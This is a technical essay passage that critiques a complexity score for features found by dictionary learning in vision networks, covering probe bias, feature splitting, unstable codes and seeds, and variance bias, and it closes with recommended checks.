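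Standardising the codes fixes K but not importance, which still rises with frequency. A fairer test would compare features that occur equally often.

### Several codes for one activation

An overcomplete dictionary may allow several equally good codes for one activation. In the cat example, the whisker feature for the activation (1.2, 1.6) has a value of 1.6 in the code that uses ears and whiskers, and 0 in the code that uses only the cat's face.

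Suppose half of all photographs have this activation and the rest have an activation of zero. Suppose also that the standardised whisker feature scores 0.65 when the solver always returns ears and whiskers. If the solver always returns the cat's face instead, the whisker feature never fires and the cat's face scores 0.65. If it switches between the two codes at random, whiskers fire in only half of the cat photographs. The activation doesn't indicate which half, so the best probe can only predict the average for cat photographs. Its R² falls to a third of its former value in every layer, which raises K from 0.65 to 0.88.

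Real solvers choose among equally good codes by a rule rather than at random, but the rule may depend on the starting point or on tiny differences between activations, and a linear probe may be unable to predict its choices. Some activations also have only one best code. This is often true when the atoms can't rebuild an activation exactly, because the closest reconstruction then lies at the edge of what they can build. Fel and colleagues don't report how many of their activations have more than one best code.

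Researchers face a similar choice when they turn a grid of positions into one value per image. Suppose ears appear at one position, with the activation (1.2, 0), and whiskers at another, with the activation (0, 1.6). Coding each position and averaging the codes gives 0.6 parts ears and 0.8 parts whiskers. Averaging the activations first gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the cat's face atom, so a sparse code would be 1 part cat's face. Fel and colleagues learned their atoms from single positions, but their equation for the class score uses one code for the whole penultimate activation, which suggests they averaged first.

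### Splitting a feature

A larger dictionary may split a grass feature into one for mown lawn and one for tall grass. Suppose 20% of images contain grass, half of it mown, and the probes for grass have an R² of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 in the four layers. If the two kinds can be distinguished only in the last layer, probes in earlier layers can predict the lawn feature only from the presence of grass. The R² for lawn is then 0.40, 0.40, 0.44 and 1, which gives a K of 0.44, compared with 0.05 for the original grass feature.

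The higher score is right for this network. But splitting also lowers importance, so one simple, important feature becomes two that are more complex and less important. A larger dictionary alone could therefore strengthen the negative link between complexity and importance.

With a continuous property, splitting can raise K even when the network has nothing further to compute. Suppose every layer stores the orientation of a curve as the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. A probe can read either number perfectly from any layer, so each has a K of 0. Now suppose a TopK SAE with one active atom cuts the circle into slices, as in the earlier example. If all orientations are equally common and the codes are standardised, the formula gives:

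| Atoms on the circle | R² for one atom's coefficient, in every layer | K |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Each coefficient is positive in a narrow range of orientations and zero elsewhere, and no weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ has that shape. The fit gets worse as the range narrows. Real layers hold more information about orientation than cos θ and sin θ, so the effect should be weaker in practice, but it could still partly explain why curve features scored among the most complex in ResNet50.

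Orientation is easy to read from vision transformers when researchers treat it as a single continuous property. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed the networks striped patterns at 36 orientations, with five stripe widths and four stripe positions. They predicted the sine and cosine of twice the angle, since stripes look the same after half a turn. The R² on held-out patterns was above 0.95 in every layer of every network they probed. Defined this way, with standardised values, orientation would have a K below 0.05 over the layers they probed. Photographs would be a harder test, because they differ from one another in many more ways than the striped patterns do.

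### Layers and probes

Fel and colleagues scored features from the penultimate layer only. If the middle layers compute a feature, use it and then discard it, the dictionary doesn't contain it, so it gets no score. A dictionary from a middle layer would include such features, but their K would depend on both how late they appear and how early they vanish.

How researchers fit the probes also matters, because a probe can fit noise in its training images. If a feature is pure noise, a probe with 2,048 inputs will have an R² of about 0.10 when it is fitted and tested on the same 20,000 images. If each channel is averaged over positions, the mean R² across ResNet50's 16 blocks would be about 0.05, giving the feature a K of 0.95 instead of 1. With only 2,000 images, K would drop to about 0.53, and the noise would look like a feature of medium complexity.

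Testing the probes on new images removes this bias. The R² may then be negative for a probe that generalises badly, and K could exceed 1. Fel and colleagues don't state whether they held out images for testing. The probe in their derivation also has no offset, which could lower the R² unless the codes and activations are centred.

### A second run

No published study seems to have computed K for the same network with several seeds or dictionary methods. Fel and colleagues accept that k-means, sparse PCA or an SAE might produce features with different properties. In their second analysis of how features reach the last layer, they used another ResNet50 and another dictionary and found the same general pattern. This suggests that the contrast between the simplest and most complex features is fairly robust, but it doesn't show how much an individual score would change.

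Importance rankings may be especially unstable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied networks in which a few extremely large values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Each SAE run rebuilt that direction from a different set of features, and those features dominated the ranking. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. In GPT-2, by contrast, the unstable features were the least important.

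Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected networks, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. ResNet50's penultimate layer is worth checking for such a direction, because the claim about sedimentation is based on the top 1% of features.

### Which features a dictionary is likely to find

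Dictionary methods choose atoms that reduce squared error, so they favour features that account for much of the variance in the activations. If networks represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, a dictionary will tend to contain too many simple features.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* tested this with known features. In the experiment described earlier, the network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, and the hard one explained about 5%. The researchers measured this by predicting the activations from each feature, whereas K's probes predict the feature from the activations.

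The gap has a large effect on methods that keep only the directions with the most variance. When the researchers kept the first two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Prevalence also affected how much variance a feature explained. In a version with two easy and two hard features, one of each kind was present in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. The rarer features explained less, though the network again computed all of them correctly.

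The bias doesn't always favour simple features. The researchers also trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an artificial image. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets did so for shape. When the images contained three objects and the task also involved relations between them, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. So simple features may not dominate ResNet50's activations, even though they dominated the small network's.

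Where the bias exists, training a dictionary to minimize reconstruction error strongly favors easy features. If an easy feature accounts for 50% of the variance and a hard one for 5%, an atom for the easy feature can remove about ten times as much error. If the easy feature varies continuously, even splitting it across more atoms may reduce the error more than adding an atom for the hard feature.

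Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features and measured how many the SAEs recovered, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other SAEs 7–9%, and the features they found were the most strongly activated ones. The artificial features differed in frequency, not in complexity, so the experiment supports only the general point that a dictionary can have low error and still miss most of the features.

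An L1 penalty adds a bias against properties that the network spreads over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a complicated behaviour always accompanies an easy cue, such as a recurring word. A visual equivalent might be a boat that always appears with blue water. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular, blue water has a strength of 1 along one atom, and the boat has a strength of 0.15 along each of ten others. With λ = 0.4, the penalty reduces every coefficient by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. Blue water keeps a coefficient of 0.8, while all ten of the boat's coefficients become zero. Basic NMF has no such penalty, so this argument applies to SAEs more than to the ResNet50 dictionary.

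That dictionary's reconstructions preserved nearly all of the network's predictions, so it is more likely that the dictionary spread a complex property over many atoms than that it failed to capture the property.

In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much. Editing features doesn't solve this, they point out, because researchers usually choose what to edit with the same biased methods. As an extreme case, they give homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a feature at every step without a linear probe being able to read it. K would then be at its maximum for that feature, even if the underlying computation were trivial.

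### Counting effective features

A related quantity gives some idea of how strongly such scores can depend on the dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer represents by measuring how evenly an SAE uses its atoms:

1. For each atom, add up the absolute values of its coefficients over all the inputs.
2. Divide by the total for all atoms to get the atom's share, p.
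3. Compute the entropy H, which is minus the sum of p × log p over the atoms.
4. The number of *effective features* is F = exp(H).

Four atoms with equal shares give F = 4. If one atom has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is 2.6. Rare and weak features therefore count for less than common, strong ones. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

The researchers tested the method on 100 toy networks, each compressing 20 features into five neurons. They calculated reference values directly from the networks' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 atoms on the activations. The SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values, so the method ranks toy networks well. This doesn't show that F is accurate for any of them, since a method that always doubled the true count would have a correlation of 1.

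For another small network, with 64 hidden neurons, they varied the dictionary from half as many atoms as neurons to 16 times as many. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, which the researchers attribute to features splitting. If one of four equal features splits into two equal halves, for example, F rises from 4 to 4.8. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The plateau is encouraging, but someone who didn't know the right penalty could get very different values of F by changing it.

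Bereska and colleagues accept that F depends on the SAE's quality, penalty, size and starting weights, and that it assumes features are directions and contribute independently. They therefore recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count. In one such comparison, training networks to resist adversarial attacks increased F by up to 100% on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

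K probably needs the same restriction. Averages of K could also weight each feature by its share p. This would stop a property that the dictionary had split into ten atoms from counting ten times, but it wouldn't correct the atoms' own scores.

### Comparing networks with identical dictionaries

Mohan and colleagues followed this principle when they compared how vision transformers represent orientation. For every network and layer, they trained an SAE with 2,048 atoms for 2,000 steps, using the same L1 penalty and the same 256 photographs. They rotated each photograph by a random angle because some orientations are more common in natural scenes, and the dictionary might otherwise have reflected that imbalance.

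They then measured how strongly each feature preferred one orientation of the stripes. To see whether the preference could be due to chance, they shuffled the orientation labels many times and repeated the measurement. The score for a layer is the share of features whose preference is stronger than in at least 95% of the shuffles. If no feature had a real preference, about 5% would still pass, so the score has a known baseline, unlike K.

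DINOv3 had more orientation-selective features than DINOv2, and training method affected the results more than network size did. To compare sizes, Mohan and colleagues measured whether patterns with similar orientations have similar activations. This measure needs no dictionary, so it does not depend on how features were defined.

Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, because they produce codes of different sparsity when two networks have activations of different sizes. For example, multiplying a network's activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the L1 penalty by only 10, so the same λ has a tenth of its former influence. Rescaling the activations first, or fixing the number of active atoms with TopK, would prevent this. The 256 photographs also came from only ten ImageNet classes, which is probably enough for stripes and edges but wouldn't be enough for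 whiskers.

### Checks that would make a score credible

Most of the problems above have inexpensive remedies. A study of complexity would be much more convincing if the researchers did the following:

- Standardise every code, report how often each feature occurs, and compare complexity with importance among equally common features.
- Solve for the codes from several starting points and set aside any feature whose values change.
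- Train dictionaries with several seeds, at least two methods and more than one size, then report how much K differs between matched features and how many features have no match.
- Fit the probes on one set of images, test them on another, and specify which layers they read and whether they average over positions.
- Score random directions in the same layer. The average R² for a random direction reflects how well earlier layers predict the layer as a whole, so it provides a baseline. If the dictionary's features had about the same range of scores as random directions, K would describe the layer and not the features.
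- Repeat the scoring with the layers of an untrained network, using the feature values from the trained one. In the experiment with 32 binary inputs, a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A sky feature might likewise get a low K because colour is easy to read from almost any transformation of the pixels, whether or not training had any effect on it.
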